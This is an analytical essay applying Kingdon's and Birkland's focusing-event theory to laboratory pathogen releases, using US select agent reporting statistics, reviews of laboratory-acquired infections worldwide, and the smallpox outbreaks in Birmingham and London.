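# Why laboratory exposures and near misses without casualties rarely become focusing events

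## What a focusing event is and what counts as a near miss

A focusing event sharply raises the attention that officials and the public give to a problem. One example is the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska in 1989. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found in *After Disaster* (1997) that public anger over the damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over how to regulate the clean-up of spills.

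Accidents in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens seldom have any such effect. In 2024 American laboratories reported 273 releases of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates because they pose a severe threat, such as Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. None of the releases made anyone ill, according to the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules. Several hundred laboratory releases a year get hardly any notice outside the profession.

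The lack of casualties only partly explains why these laboratory exposures and near misses rarely become focusing events. The standard definition of a focusing event also covers events that only reveal a danger, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant drew a great deal of attention without killing anyone.

### Problems, policies and politics

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon interviewed people working on health care and transport policy in the United States to learn why some issues get serious consideration while others never do. In his account, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) summarise in *During Disaster*, three streams run side by side. The problem stream holds the matters that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds the solutions that specialists have ready.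 The politics stream consists of the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

Policy change becomes possible when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together. Kingdon called the short period when this happens a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs are people or groups who use the window to promote a solution they already favour, by attaching it to whatever problem has just come up.

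Problems reach officials in several ways, including indicators, which are statistics that show a problem building up, such as the crime rate, and feedback from existing programmes, such as a poor evaluation. Kingdon thought that these often get no attention without a push, which a focusing event can supply. He used the term loosely, for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on (his example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine) or a policymaker's own experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposes to keep only the crisis or disaster, since nothing else on Kingdon's list happens at a definite time and place.

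Each of the 273 releases is an event, and the total is an indicator. The distinction matters because the public mostly hears about laboratory accidents as numbers, which are less effective than events at getting an issue onto an agenda.

DeLeo and colleagues place indicators and events on a continuum, and sort hazards by how fast the indicators mount and how long the effects last. The indicators of SARS mounted fast in 2003 and the outbreak was mostly over within months, which is the pattern of the classic focusing event. The indicators of COVID-19 also mounted fast, but its effects lasted. The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s were short and small, and American policymakers gave them little attention. Avian influenza lingered for years with few human cases, and officials had time to prepare for a pandemic that did not come. Laboratory exposures, at a few hundred reports a year, seem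 closest to avian influenza. On DeLeo and colleagues' account, problems of that kind tend to lead to adjustments to existing arrangements and seldom to an overhaul.

### Birkland's definition

Kingdon never defined "focusing event" tightly enough to test, but Birkland did in 1997. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a definable area or community of interest, or reveals the possibility of future harm to one. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

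Suddenness matters because it brings on what the economist Anthony Downs called "alarmed discovery", the phase in which many people become aware of a problem at once and have not yet considered what solving it would require. A sudden event need not surprise experts. Birkland points out that they know aircraft will crash and tankers will leak but cannot know where or when, while elected officials and general reporters do not expect the event at all. A needle-stick in a high-containment laboratory fits this description fairly well, since the biosafety officer has a procedure for it and a member of Congress has probably never thought about it. An infection fits less well because weeks may pass before symptoms or a blood test reveal it, and by then there may be no single moment to identify as the event.

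The criterion "relatively rare" doesn't specify what the event is compared with. Birkland suspects that events which become frequent may stop working as focusing events, and releases of select agents are reported 273 times a year, or more than five times a week. But whether an event counts as rare depends on how one defines its class. An accident with a needle that has held Ebola virus can be described as a finger prick, which is routine in laboratory medicine, or as a finger prick with an Ebola needle, which is not. Whoever first describes the event in public has some choice between the two.

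The clause on harm in Birkland's definition of a focusing event allows for near misses because it covers an event that is "harmful or revealing the possibility of future harms". Birkland wrote it that way because Kingdon had noticed that a crisis can serve as a warning of a worse one. A failed seal or a mislabelled shipment that infects nobody can therefore qualify. However, near misses are harder to capture in the data Birkland collected to measure an event's size, which were the number of people killed, the value of the property damaged and the number of people the event might reasonably affect. For a near miss, the deaths and the damage are zero, which leaves only an estimate of who might have suffered.

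In Birkland's view, reporters can be counted on to cover an event with vivid images and sympathetic victims, and most disasters have both. A laboratory exposure usually has neither, so someone has to argue that it was dangerous. That argument involves a pathogen most readers have never heard of and a chain of further failures that did not occur.

Harm is easier to see when it is concentrated in one place or group. Kingdon's example was the aeroplane crash. Flying is safer than driving, but a crash kills many people at once in one place, while road deaths are scattered. A laboratory accident is also local, and puts at risk the staff of one building, perhaps their families, and in the worst case the neighbouring town. But the people actually exposed are often two or three employees of the institution that had the accident, who are identifiable but have little political influence as a group.

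The last condition is the one laboratory accidents most plainly fail. A laboratory must report a release to the federal program immediately, but there is no such deadline for telling the public. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025), which gives the total for 2024, is dated September 2025. The public could therefore have waited some twenty months to learn of a release in January 2024, unless the institution or a journalist disclosed it sooner. The rules inform officials first for good reason, since regulators have to act quickly, but the delay also has a political effect. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that after an event some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it. Containing it is easier if the event is over, and the corrective action complete, before the public hears of it.

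In principle, then, a near miss can meet all five conditions, but it seldom does. The reason may be the lack of casualties itself or something that tends to accompany it, such as late disclosure.

### Potential events and the measurement of attention

Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw. Under his theory, a researcher identifies an event by its features, watches what happens and only then judges how focal it was. He has generally looked for effects in the two years after an event. That window is a convention, and he grants that some events fade much sooner and others last far longer.

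Researchers usually measure attention by counting how often a topic comes up in the Congressional Record, the running transcript of what members say on the floor of Congress, and in a national newspaper, usually the *New York Times*. They also count bills, witnesses at hearings and television stories. DeLeo and colleagues used the first two sources to study infectious disease. They counted mentions of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, avian influenza and swine influenza in 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, and estimated how far the number of human cases worldwide predicted those mentions.

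COVID-19 had by far the largest effect, but the result for avian influenza is more relevant here. An increase of roughly eight human cases was associated with about 32% more entries in the Congressional Record, while for SARS an increase of about 685 cases was associated with 16% more. (These percentages are unconverted regression coefficients. If the model has the usual logarithmic form, 32% should be about 37%, which does not affect the argument.) Eight cases worldwide are a small harm, so Congress was presumably discussing the pandemic that might follow. The study cannot show this, because it counts mentions and does not record what members said. But it does suggest that harm that has not yet happened can hold a legislature's attention, at least when officials and scientists are already warning of it.

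The same study gives reason not to treat the five conditions as a pass-or-fail test. DeLeo and colleagues scored COVID-19 on Birkland's criteria and found that it was rare and harmful, but neither sudden nor concentrated in one area. They also judged that officials and the public did not learn of it at the same time. It Still took over the agenda. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026), by contrast, treats the pandemic as a prime example of a focusing event. The disagreement is partly over words and partly a result of the criteria, which leave room for judgement. The *New York Times* first reported on the new virus on January 6, 2020, two days after the US Food and Drug Administration had issued emergency protocols for testing. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that the public learned later than officials largely because wide coverage began only in February and March.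 Dating public knowledge from the first report would reduce the gap to two days.

### What an event can do by itself

Focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but they do not create new policies by themselves, and an event may well be followed by no change at all. Birkland's early work could leave the impression that an event occurs, people learn what went wrong and policy improves. In his 2019 paper, he calls this account mechanistic and at best incomplete.

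In his examples, either the solution existed before the event or the institution's powers limited the choice. Within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, many of whose provisions the political right had wanted for years. The commission to investigate the attacks was not created until more than a year later. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and much else, and Congress ended up with tougher penalties and more money for school security, which were among the few things it had the power to enact. For laboratories, it therefore matters who had a proposal ready when an accident became known. If nobody did, even a well-publicised accident may not change policy.

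One event may not always be enough to open a policy window. Kingdon noticed that every mention of air accidents in his interviews came in 1979, after two aircraft had collided over San Diego and, some months later, a DC-10 had crashed in Chicago. A second accident can make the first look like part of a trend rather than a fluke. O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, tested this idea with floods. She examined when US states adopted policies to buy out flood-prone land, and built indices of the floods over the preceding ten years. Single events did act as triggers, as the classic theory holds. Accumulated events over the three years before a change also seemed to matter, a result she describes as exploratory. DeLeo and colleagues cite her for the claim that one-off events tend not to open windows, which is stronger than her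 evidence supports.

It is unclear whether this carries over to laboratories. If it does, a series of small accidents could focus attention in a way that a single one cannot. But every flood leaves people who remember it, whereas a near miss may leave only a form in a regulator's files, and nobody will notice a series of near misses unless someone reads the forms together.

### Three Mile Island

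The closest thing to a laboratory near miss in Birkland's work is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. It is widely considered the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, but it did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one.

Birkland compared how Congress dealt with Three Mile Island and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. After the Exxon Valdez, environmental groups testified more often and mentioned particular spills by name. Oil companies testified less often, and when they did, they talked about spills in general. Birkland expected the nuclear industry to behave similarly, but its representatives were far more willing to testify about the accident. Because the damage was disputed, they could present Three Mile Island as a success in which redundant safety systems had worked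 and the public had stayed safe.

Another reason Birkland gives is that nuclear power was already a polarised subject by 1979, and support for it had been collapsing for five years or more, so an event could change less. It is impossible to tell from a single accident how much was due to the invisible harm and how much to the politics. Still, people can argue after any near miss that the system worked, and laboratory regulators do. The Federal Select Agent Program closes its report for 2024 by citing the "small number of reported incidents", noting that no release caused illness and concluding that laboratories continue to work as safely as possible. That may be right, but when a worker takes antibiotics after an exposure and stays well, this is evidence both that the last safeguard held and that the earlier ones failed, and the event itself does not determine which fact people will talk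 about.

### Exposures, infections, releases and near misses

A laboratory exposure occurs when laboratory work brings a person into contact, or possible contact, with a pathogen or toxin, whether or not the person becomes ill. If the pathogen establishes itself in the body, the person has a laboratory-acquired infection, with or without symptoms. Most exposures do not lead to infection. In 2023, the Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports of releases, and one worker became ill.

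In the US rules, a "release" is an occupational exposure or an escape of the agent beyond the primary containment barriers, such as the ventilated cabinet in which a worker opens a tube. A release can therefore take place entirely within one room. The rules treat theft (someone takes the agent without authority) and loss (the laboratory cannot account for it) separately.

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses overlap with exposures, but a vial of live virus in an unlocked cupboard is a near miss even if nobody has touched it. An accident is casualty-free if it caused no death and no recorded illness or injury. This definition depends on what is recorded, and a laboratory that does not look for infections will not record any. An infection without symptoms also counts as casualty-free.

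Biosafety levels set out the protective measures a laboratory needs for its work. US laboratories that handle select agents range from level 2 to level 4, the maximum containment level. Of the 230 organisations registered to hold select agents at the end of 2024, 181 had approval for work at level 3 and eight for level 4.

### Questions for each case

These terms let us ask the same questions about accidents that differ widely in date, country and pathogen. Five of the questions are Birkland's criteria. Another concerns the disclosure lag, the time between an event and the first public report of it. The lag differs from Birkland's condition of simultaneous knowledge, which compares when the public and officials learn of an event. If a laboratory finds a forgotten vial after forty years and announces it the same week, the lag since the original mistake is forty years, but officials and the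 public learn of it together. The remaining questions concern what followed within two years.

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Was it sudden? | Whether there was a datable event, or a condition that came to light bit by bit |
| Was it relatively rare? | How often comparable laboratories report the same kind of failure with the same kind of agent |
| Did it do harm or reveal future harm? | Recorded deaths and illness; where there were none, what investigators thought could have happened |
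| Was the harm, actual or possible, concentrated? | Whether one can name the site, the town or the group at risk |
| Did officials and the public learn of it together? | The date officials knew, set against the date of the first public report |
| How long was the disclosure lag? | The time from the event to the first public report |
| What followed within two years? | National news coverage, a legislative hearing, a binding rule |

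The outcomes in the last row are in rough order of difficulty. An accident may get a week of national coverage but no hearing, or a hearing but no rule. A rule issued within two years of an accident is not necessarily a result of it, because agencies may have already drafted the text. Where the record shows who proposed the rule and when, readers can tell whether the accident started the process or only sped it up.

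## What the incident records show

Answering those questions about an accident requires a date, a place and a first public report. For most American laboratory accidents, the public has none of these, only an annual total of accidents.

### From a needlestick to a statistic

If a technician in a registered laboratory pricks her finger while injecting a mouse with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a lingering fever, her employer must immediately notify the Federal Select Agent Program on APHIS/CDC Form 3, which is also used to report thefts and losses. The program is run by the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

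Program staff then decide whether the accident could have exposed anyone. The regulations, quoted in USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021) on the year 2020, count any "reasonably anticipated" contact through the skin, the eyes, a wound or the air as an occupational exposure, so nobody has to prove that bacteria entered the technician's finger. Her employer meanwhile offers her a medical assessment, blood tests and perhaps antibiotics. If she stays well, there is normally no further action.

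A laboratory worker who pricked herself with a needle would be one of about 13 people in the 2020 figures who injured themselves with a needle or another sharp object, among 158 reported releases. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 mentions needlesticks as an example of what can cause a release but gives no number for them, so her accident would appear only as one of 273 reported releases.

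Most reports come from laboratories that are not registered to hold select agents. In 2024, these laboratories sent in 190 of the 273 reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received health services afterwards. Typically, a hospital laboratory grows bacteria from the blood of a patient with an unexplained fever, a technician handles the culture on an open bench, and a later test shows that it is *Brucella*. The hospital did not know it had a select agent, but it must still report the release. In 2020, 84 of the 89 reports from unregistered laboratories concerned work done outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment.

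About 70% of the 273 releases took place in laboratories that did not normally work with select agents, usually because a patient or an animal had brought the infection in. The 83 reports from registered laboratories are closer to what most people would imagine, which is failures in places that study anthrax and Ebola. Their causes are also more varied. In 2020 equipment failures were the most common, with 19 reports, followed by spills, faulty protective gear and sharps.

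Most reports of loss turn out to be record-keeping errors. Of the nine in 2024, one laboratory recovered its material and the others traced the discrepancy to their records. Between 2003 and 2006, three laboratories could not account for infected mice, and investigators concluded that other mice had eaten them or that staff had sterilised them by mistake along with the bedding. But in 2013 a laboratory lost a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. The FBI found no criminal intent, and that year's report to Congress covers the loss in two lines.

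### What the law keeps confidential

The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 requires the two departments to tell Congress each year the "number and nature" of the notifications they receive. The section of the US Code that contains this requirement, 42 U.S.C. 262a, also exempts the notifications themselves from Freedom of Information Act requests. The exemption, in subsection (h), also covers records that would show which laboratory holds which agent. Its obvious purpose is security, since a list of laboratories that hold plague would be useful to a thief.

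John Greenewald, who runs an archive of government documents called The Black Vault, asked CDC for all the reports to Congress on thefts, losses and releases. CDC (2017) relied on this subsection in its reply, sending him 38 pages that covered 2003 to 2015 and withholding some information from them. The pages give the pathogen and the outcome but don't name the institutions, which are described in phrases such as "a university research laboratory" or "a veterinary medical teaching hospital".

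In 2008 a routine test found brucellosis in a cow whose herd stood next to a brucellosis research facility. The departments suspended the institution's research, and USDA fined it $425,000. Despite these serious consequences, the report to Congress does not name the institution, though it gives the amount of the fine.

The exemption binds federal agencies responding to records requests. It does not stop a laboratory from announcing its own accident, though the laboratory gains little by doing so if there were no casualties.

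The program first published an annual report for the general public in June 2016. CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) linked the report to an internal review and to a federal committee's recommendations on the select agent rules. Julie Steenhuysen of Reuters wrote in *First ever biosafety report details 199 mishaps with toxic agents* that the handling of select agents had been criticized since federal laboratories mishandled several pathogens in 2014. So the public has an annual count partly because a few accidents did attract attention.

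### What the departments counted

The figures below for 2003 to 2015 come from the reports that CDC released. The 2020 figures come from USDA and HHS, and the 2023 and 2024 figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program. The first row starts on February 7, 2003, when the reporting rule took effect. USDA and HHS confirmed no theft in any of these years.

| Period | Reports of loss | Reports of release | Counted as a release or exposure after review | Workers ill |
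|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | 28 | 46 | 5 | 7 |
| 2007 | 9 | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| 2008 | 13 | 103 | 2 | 1 |
| 2009 | 17 | 196 | 1 | 1 |
| 2010 | 25 | 250 | 3 | 2 |
| 2011 | 12 | 235 | 1 | 1 |
| 2012 | 9 | 238 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013 | 20 | 199 | 2 | 1 |
| 2014 | 10 | 185 | 168 | 2 |
| 2015 | 12 | 233 | 201 | 0 |
| 2020 | 13 | 158 | 134 | 1 |
| 2023 | 8 | 215 | not given | 1 |
| 2024 | 9 | 273 | 231 | 0 |

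The number of releases after review rose from 2 in 2013 to 168 in 2014 because the departments changed what they counted. Until 2013 they generally called a release "confirmed" only if it had made a worker or an animal ill, however badly containment had failed. From 2014 they counted every report that met the legal definition. The report for 2012 lists no confirmed releases, although people involved in 187 of that year's incidents had received medical evaluation or treatment.

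The rise in reports during the first years is harder to explain. Laboratories reported about a dozen possible releases a year up to 2006 and 250 in 2010. Greater willingness to report seems more likely than a twentyfold increase in accidents, and at least 153 of the 2010 reports came from clinical and other laboratories exempt from registration. If so, the early totals were low mainly because few laboratories were reporting.

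Counts of reports, releases and exposed people are easy to confuse. For 2015, the program received 233 reports of release. Reviewers set aside 32 as spills that had stayed within containment, leaving 201 releases. Two of those involved a bacterium that attacks only rice plants, leaving 199 occupational exposures, which put as many as 908 people at risk. Steenhuysen's headline used 199, but 233 and 908 were also official figures. *Experts Warn Lab Leaks 'Surprisingly Common' After NIH Confirms Possible Exposure*, in the newsletter tdefender, gives 143 for 2022, attributing the figure to the federal program and describing it as releases with occupational exposure. If that is right, the comparable figure for 2024 is 231, not 273.

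Over the years in the table, laboratories reported 2,389 possible releases and 18 workers fell ill, or about one illness per 130 reports. All the workers whose outcome the reports describe recovered or returned to work. The Federal Select Agent Program knows of no death among workers in regulated laboratories since 2003, and of no illness in the general public caused by their work.

These figures include only incidents that somebody noticed. The five confirmed releases of 2003–2006 came to light because seven people became ill, and would probably have gone unreported if they had stayed well. In one case, three workers had misidentified a virulent strain of *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia, and so handled it with too little protection. In another, investigators never found out how a researcher had caught *Brucella*.

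Blood tests sometimes reveal unnoticed infections, but the rules do not require routine testing and not every laboratory does it. In 2015, annual screening at two institutions found three workers with new antibodies to a select agent. None of them had symptoms, and no known accident explained the antibodies. Two of the three also worked with sheep, which can carry the bacterium, so their infections may not have come from the laboratory. In 2012, two workers tested positive for the same bacterium and one had been ill, but both might have caught it elsewhere, and the departments did not count them as confirmed cases. A count of zero illnesses in a given year therefore means that no laboratory reported an illness that the reviewers attributed to laboratory exposure.

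### How much a year without illness can prove

Even if the count for 2024 is complete, it is a small sample from which to judge a small risk. Let *p* be the chance that one exposure makes somebody ill, and assume that it is the same for every exposure and that exposures are independent. The chance of seeing no illness in *n* exposures is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that fits such a record at the 95% level, set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

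*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. With 231 exposures and no illnesses in 2024, the upper bound is 3/231, or about 1.3% (1 in 77). The records for that year are hard to reconcile with a higher average risk of illness per exposure, but they are compatible with any lower risk, including zero.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of *n*. Counting the 945 people who received health services lowers it to 0.3%. But people exposed together in one room are not independent trials, and CDC's report for 2015 acknowledges that some of the people counted may never have encountered a live agent. Counting only the 69 people from registered laboratories raises the bound to 4.3%, or one in 23. All three figures come from the same year, which had no recorded cases. They also apply to people who received medical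 attention and, in many cases, preventive drugs. Their risk is lower than the risk from untreated exposure, and some viruses have no such drugs.

The calculation is least informative about a rare pathogen that spreads between people. Where the American reports identify the cause of a worker's illness, it is *Brucella*, *Francisella*, the Q fever bacterium *Coxiella burnetii* or a poultry virus that inflames the eyes, none of which spreads easily between people. If, to take an invented number, five of the 231 exposures in 2024 had involved a virus that does, 3/*n* would be too crude for so small a group, and the exact formula would give an upper bound of 45%. A virus that infected two out of every five people exposed to it could therefore have caused no illness that year.

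*p* also excludes what happens after the first infection, for which the relevant record is that of outbreaks. Regulated laboratories went 22 calendar years, from 2003 to 2024, without a reported illness in the general public. If each year is treated as one trial, the same rule gives an upper bound of 3/22, or about one outbreak every seven years. The true frequency may be far lower. But we can't use these data to limit how many people an outbreak would affect, because there has been none to measure.

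### The published record worldwide

Such outbreaks have occurred outside the American program. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists three escapes of the SARS virus from Asian laboratories within nine months. The first, in Singapore in August 2003, led to 84 exposures and one case. The second, in Taiwan that December, led to 74 exposures and one case. The virus spread no further after either escape. The third, in Beijing in April 2004, led to 747 exposures and 11 cases.

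Blacksell and colleagues found 309 laboratory-acquired infections and eight deaths over the whole period. *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of meningitis, killed three people, and plague killed two. *Salmonella*, Ebola virus and the agent of mad cow disease killed one each. Select agents caused a small share of the infections. Half were with a single type of *Salmonella*, and four out of five involved pathogens in the second of the four risk groups, which are common in teaching and hospital laboratories. The federal count leaves out most infections of this sort because *Salmonella* is not a select agent.

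The review also lists 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories. Most infected nobody, but a 2019 escape from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, that had used expired disinfectant is linked to 10,528 cases of brucellosis. That is 34 times the number of laboratory-acquired infections in the whole review, so an average across these accidents would mean very little.

Blacksell and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for phrases such as "laboratory-acquired infection" and "pathogen escape". They also drew on the accident database of the American Biological Safety Association, the outbreak-alert service ProMED and a Belgian biosafety site, and accepted texts in English, Chinese and German. They kept 94 of 164 reports and discarded reports of exposures in which nobody became infected. Their total of infections therefore leaves out accidents without consequences, the largest part of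 what the American program records.

The result depends heavily on who reports accidents. Nine online reports supplied 166 of the 309 infections, more than the 85 journal articles did, and a single *Salmonella* outbreak among American students and laboratory staff accounted for 109. The United States accounts for 238 infections and Africa for five. American journals, health agencies and reporters take an interest in laboratory accidents, which probably explains more of this gap than any difference in safety. Blacksell and colleagues think their data may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

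The American reports to Congress allow a small check of this. They describe three workers who fell ill with Q fever, two in 2014 and one in 2020, and two whose eyes became inflamed from the poultry virus between 2003 and 2006. Neither pathogen appears in Blacksell and colleagues' list of causes. The review may have excluded the Q fever patients because they worked with animals. Even so, a careful search of the literature left out cases that the American government had investigated and described to Congress.

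However, the review counts two fatal plague infections in American laboratories, while the federal program reports no deaths since 2003. This may be because the review starts three years earlier, or because the program exempts some weakened strains from its rules and so would not count a death from one.

Surveying laboratories directly finds more infections than searching the literature. In 1951 the microbiologists Sulkin and Pike published a survey of about 5,000 American laboratories that found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that infections may have become less frequent since then because practice and equipment have improved. That is plausible, but the fall in numbers cannot establish it, because the earlier figure comes from a survey and the later one from a literature search.

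*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the same researchers, analysed 250 reports from 2000 to 2024 and counted 712 infections, a much higher figure. It attributes 276 infections and eight deaths to research laboratories, and 227 infections and five deaths to clinical ones. Three additional years can hardly have more than doubled the total, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two teams searched and what they included. Needles, poor technique and missing protection recur in both reviews, which are useful for learning how people become infected. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many laboratory workers there are worldwide or how many accidents they have.

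### A steady stream and Birkland's criteria

A single needlestick may be sudden, local and frightening, but little of that comes through in an annual total. The total has no single date, so the most a newspaper can report as sudden is the document's publication.

Rarity is the criterion for a focusing event that the reported incidents most clearly fail, because the official categories group accidents by mechanism. The 2020 table has a row for needles and other sharps but none for Ebola virus, so even a prick from a needle contaminated with Ebola virus would count as another sharps injury.

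The harm is also widely spread. The 945 people who received health services in 2024 worked for some 230 institutions, about four people at each. The public does not know which institutions these were, so no town can learn from the annual report that it was at risk. The official count also used to take even longer than it does now. The first report in CDC's collection is dated November 2007 and covers a period starting in February 2003.

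The one criterion still unresolved is harm or the possibility of future harm. With at most one illness a year, there is little actual harm to report. To recognize possible future harm, a reader needs to know which pathogen was involved and which barrier failed. The annual reports give these details for the few accidents that infected someone, but almost never for the rest.

In her 2016 news coverage of 199 possible exposures, Steenhuysen told readers that there had been several close calls, but the only accidents she described were transfers of live anthrax in May and June 2015. Their timing matched earlier news of shipments from a military base in Utah. The head of the Association of Public Health Laboratories told her that on a quick reading he had seen no incidents of great significance.

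People who want laboratory accidents to get more attention have their best evidence in the number of accidents, but that number can also make the accidents seem less alarming. In November 2025 a worker at a federal laboratory in Montana may have been exposed to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus but did not become infected. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright told tdefender that about five such events take place every week in the United States, Canada and Britain. He presumably meant this as a warning, but someone who hears that figure and has never heard of anyone dying from such accidents may well conclude that they are routine.

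## Smallpox at the Birmingham medical school, 1966 and 1978

Two smallpox outbreaks linked to the University of Birmingham's medical school provide details, missing from annual totals, that might explain why one accident draws attention and another does not. The first known patient in each was a photographer, and both photographers worked in the same studio and darkroom, one floor above a laboratory that grew smallpox virus. In 1966 about seventy people caught the disease and nobody died. In 1978 two people caught it and one died. People fell ill in both outbreaks, so the comparison is between mild and deadly harm.

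### A mild outbreak, 1966

The first photographer, a 23-year-old man who had never been vaccinated against smallpox, developed a fever on February 18, 1966. A rash followed, which a doctor attributed to a drug, and he soon felt well enough to return to work. He had variola minor, the milder form of smallpox. *Smallpox in Non-Endemic Countries*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's history *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, traces the infection from him to his fiancée, his parents, a schoolteacher and a 72-year-old man in a pub. From them it spread across the West Midlands, and cases later appeared in Wales and Lancashire.

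Doctors mistook many of the early cases for chickenpox or influenza. They recognised smallpox only at the end of April, ten weeks after the photographer fell ill, when at least 25 people had caught it. In August a health minister told Parliament there had been 69 cases (Hansard, 1966). *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (1980), from a government inquiry led by the microbiologist R. A. Shooter, gives the figure as 73.

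The outbreak did get some attention. An MP raised it in the Commons on May 3, and the Minister of Health replied that it was "a mild form of smallpox" (Hansard 1966). Demand for vaccine was heavy enough to delay some deliveries by a day or two. But people assumed that a traveller had brought the disease in. Smallpox was still endemic in many countries, and the West Midlands had a growing immigrant population. In June, a minister told the Commons that he did not know the outbreak's origin, and an MP then asked him about health checks at the ports (Hansard 1966).

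The assumption was less well supported than it seemed. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* lists no importation into any European country in 1966, although Shooter mentions other British cases that year with no apparent link to the Midlands. Several people also already had reason to consider the laboratory as a possible source. An American public health observer recorded in May 1966 that the earliest known patient worked directly above a department experimenting with variola minor, and that nobody had investigated whether the ventilation connected the two floors. Peter Wildy, the head of that department, was worried enough to invite two outside experts to inspect the laboratory. They were satisfied with its precautions, and the city's medical officer of health received a copy of their report.

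Neither the university nor the city held a formal inquiry into the source. The university did set up a committee on dangerous organisms that year, but Shooter does not connect it with the outbreak.

When Shooter reviewed the records twelve years later, he found that the laboratory had inoculated thirty culture dishes with variola minor on February 7, 1966, and harvested them on February 10. The photographer fell ill eleven days after the inoculation and eight days after the harvest, both within smallpox's usual incubation period of seven to seventeen days. Staff had also worked with the virus on open benches. Shooter thought the laboratory was the likely source but that it was too late to be sure, because the techniques of 1978 could not distinguish the outbreak strain from the laboratory's.

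### Two deaths in London, 1973

A London outbreak between the two in Birmingham helps test whether deaths alone explain the difference. On February 28, 1973, a laboratory assistant at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine visited the school's poxvirus laboratory and watched staff harvest variola major, the deadlier form of smallpox virus, from infected eggs on an open bench. She fell ill on March 11 and spent several days in a general hospital ward before a colleague took scrapings from her skin and an electron microscope revealed the virus. By then she had infected a couple visiting the patient in the next bed, both of whom died. A nurse who had looked after them became the fourth case.

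There was never much doubt that the laboratory was the source, since the assistant had stood in it and tests later matched her infection to a strain in use there. The government appointed a committee of inquiry, and laboratories received an interim safety code in June 1973. A working party then recommended a permanent body of experts, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, to advise the government on which laboratories were fit to hold the most dangerous organisms.

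The group first met in November 1975, more than two and a half years after the deaths. Laboratories took part voluntarily. The working party had said the system would eventually need legal backing, but the government did not provide it. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 covered laboratories along with other workplaces. Two deaths from an obvious source had led to an inquiry and a code, but no binding rule specific to laboratories that held smallpox.

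### Janet Parker, 1978

Janet Parker, a medical photographer aged 40, fell ill on August 11, 1978. Her doctors also suspected a drug rash at first. On August 24 a Birmingham hospital sent fluid from her blisters to the regional smallpox laboratory, which was below her workplace. Its head, Henry Bedson, examined the sample and found particles characteristic of a pox virus. Parker died on September 11. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Her father died of a heart attack in quarantine, and Bedson died after an apparent suicide attempt.

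This time suspicion fell on the laboratory almost at once. A local committee met on August 28, four days after the diagnosis, and considered whether the virus had spread from the laboratory to the floor above. On August 30 the Secretary of State for Social Services, David Ennals, asked Shooter to investigate. Parker was still alive, so her death cannot have prompted the inquiry, but she was obviously in danger. Of the 573 people who caught smallpox in European outbreaks started by travellers between 1959 and 1974, 90 died.

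The case was international news. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* reports that eight countries demanded vaccination certificates from everyone arriving from Britain, and that the World Health Organization (WHO) recruited information officers to deal with inquiries. In Britain more than 300 people went into quarantine.

Shooter's team had no doubt that Parker had caught a strain used in the laboratory, and found that others had noticed some of the laboratory's shortcomings. An inspector from the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group spent half a day there in February 1976, but nobody told the inspector about the 1966 outbreak. The group approved the laboratory although it had no airlock or shower. WHO inspectors visited in May 1978 and found that the facilities fell short of WHO standards, but WHO did not tell the British government. On the day Parker was diagnosed, Bedson received a further letter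 in which an inspector urged that the laboratory upgrade or stop smallpox work as soon as possible.

### The prosecution and the disputed route

The Health and Safety Executive, which enforced the 1974 Act, prosecuted the university. Ennals had Shooter's report by late December 1978, but his lawyers advised him not to publish it before the case ended. He sent advance copies to the parties concerned, including ASTMS, a union with members in laboratories. Its general secretary, Clive Jenkins, gave the report to the press. In a January 1979 debate recorded in Hansard, the MP Jeff Rooker complained that every newspaper had printed the details while the rules on pending trials stopped the Commons from discussing the university's part.

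The magistrates dismissed the case and gave no public reasons. The government did not publish the report until July 1980. In the foreword, the new Secretary of State, Patrick Jenkin, wrote that the way the outbreak occurred "remained unexplained".

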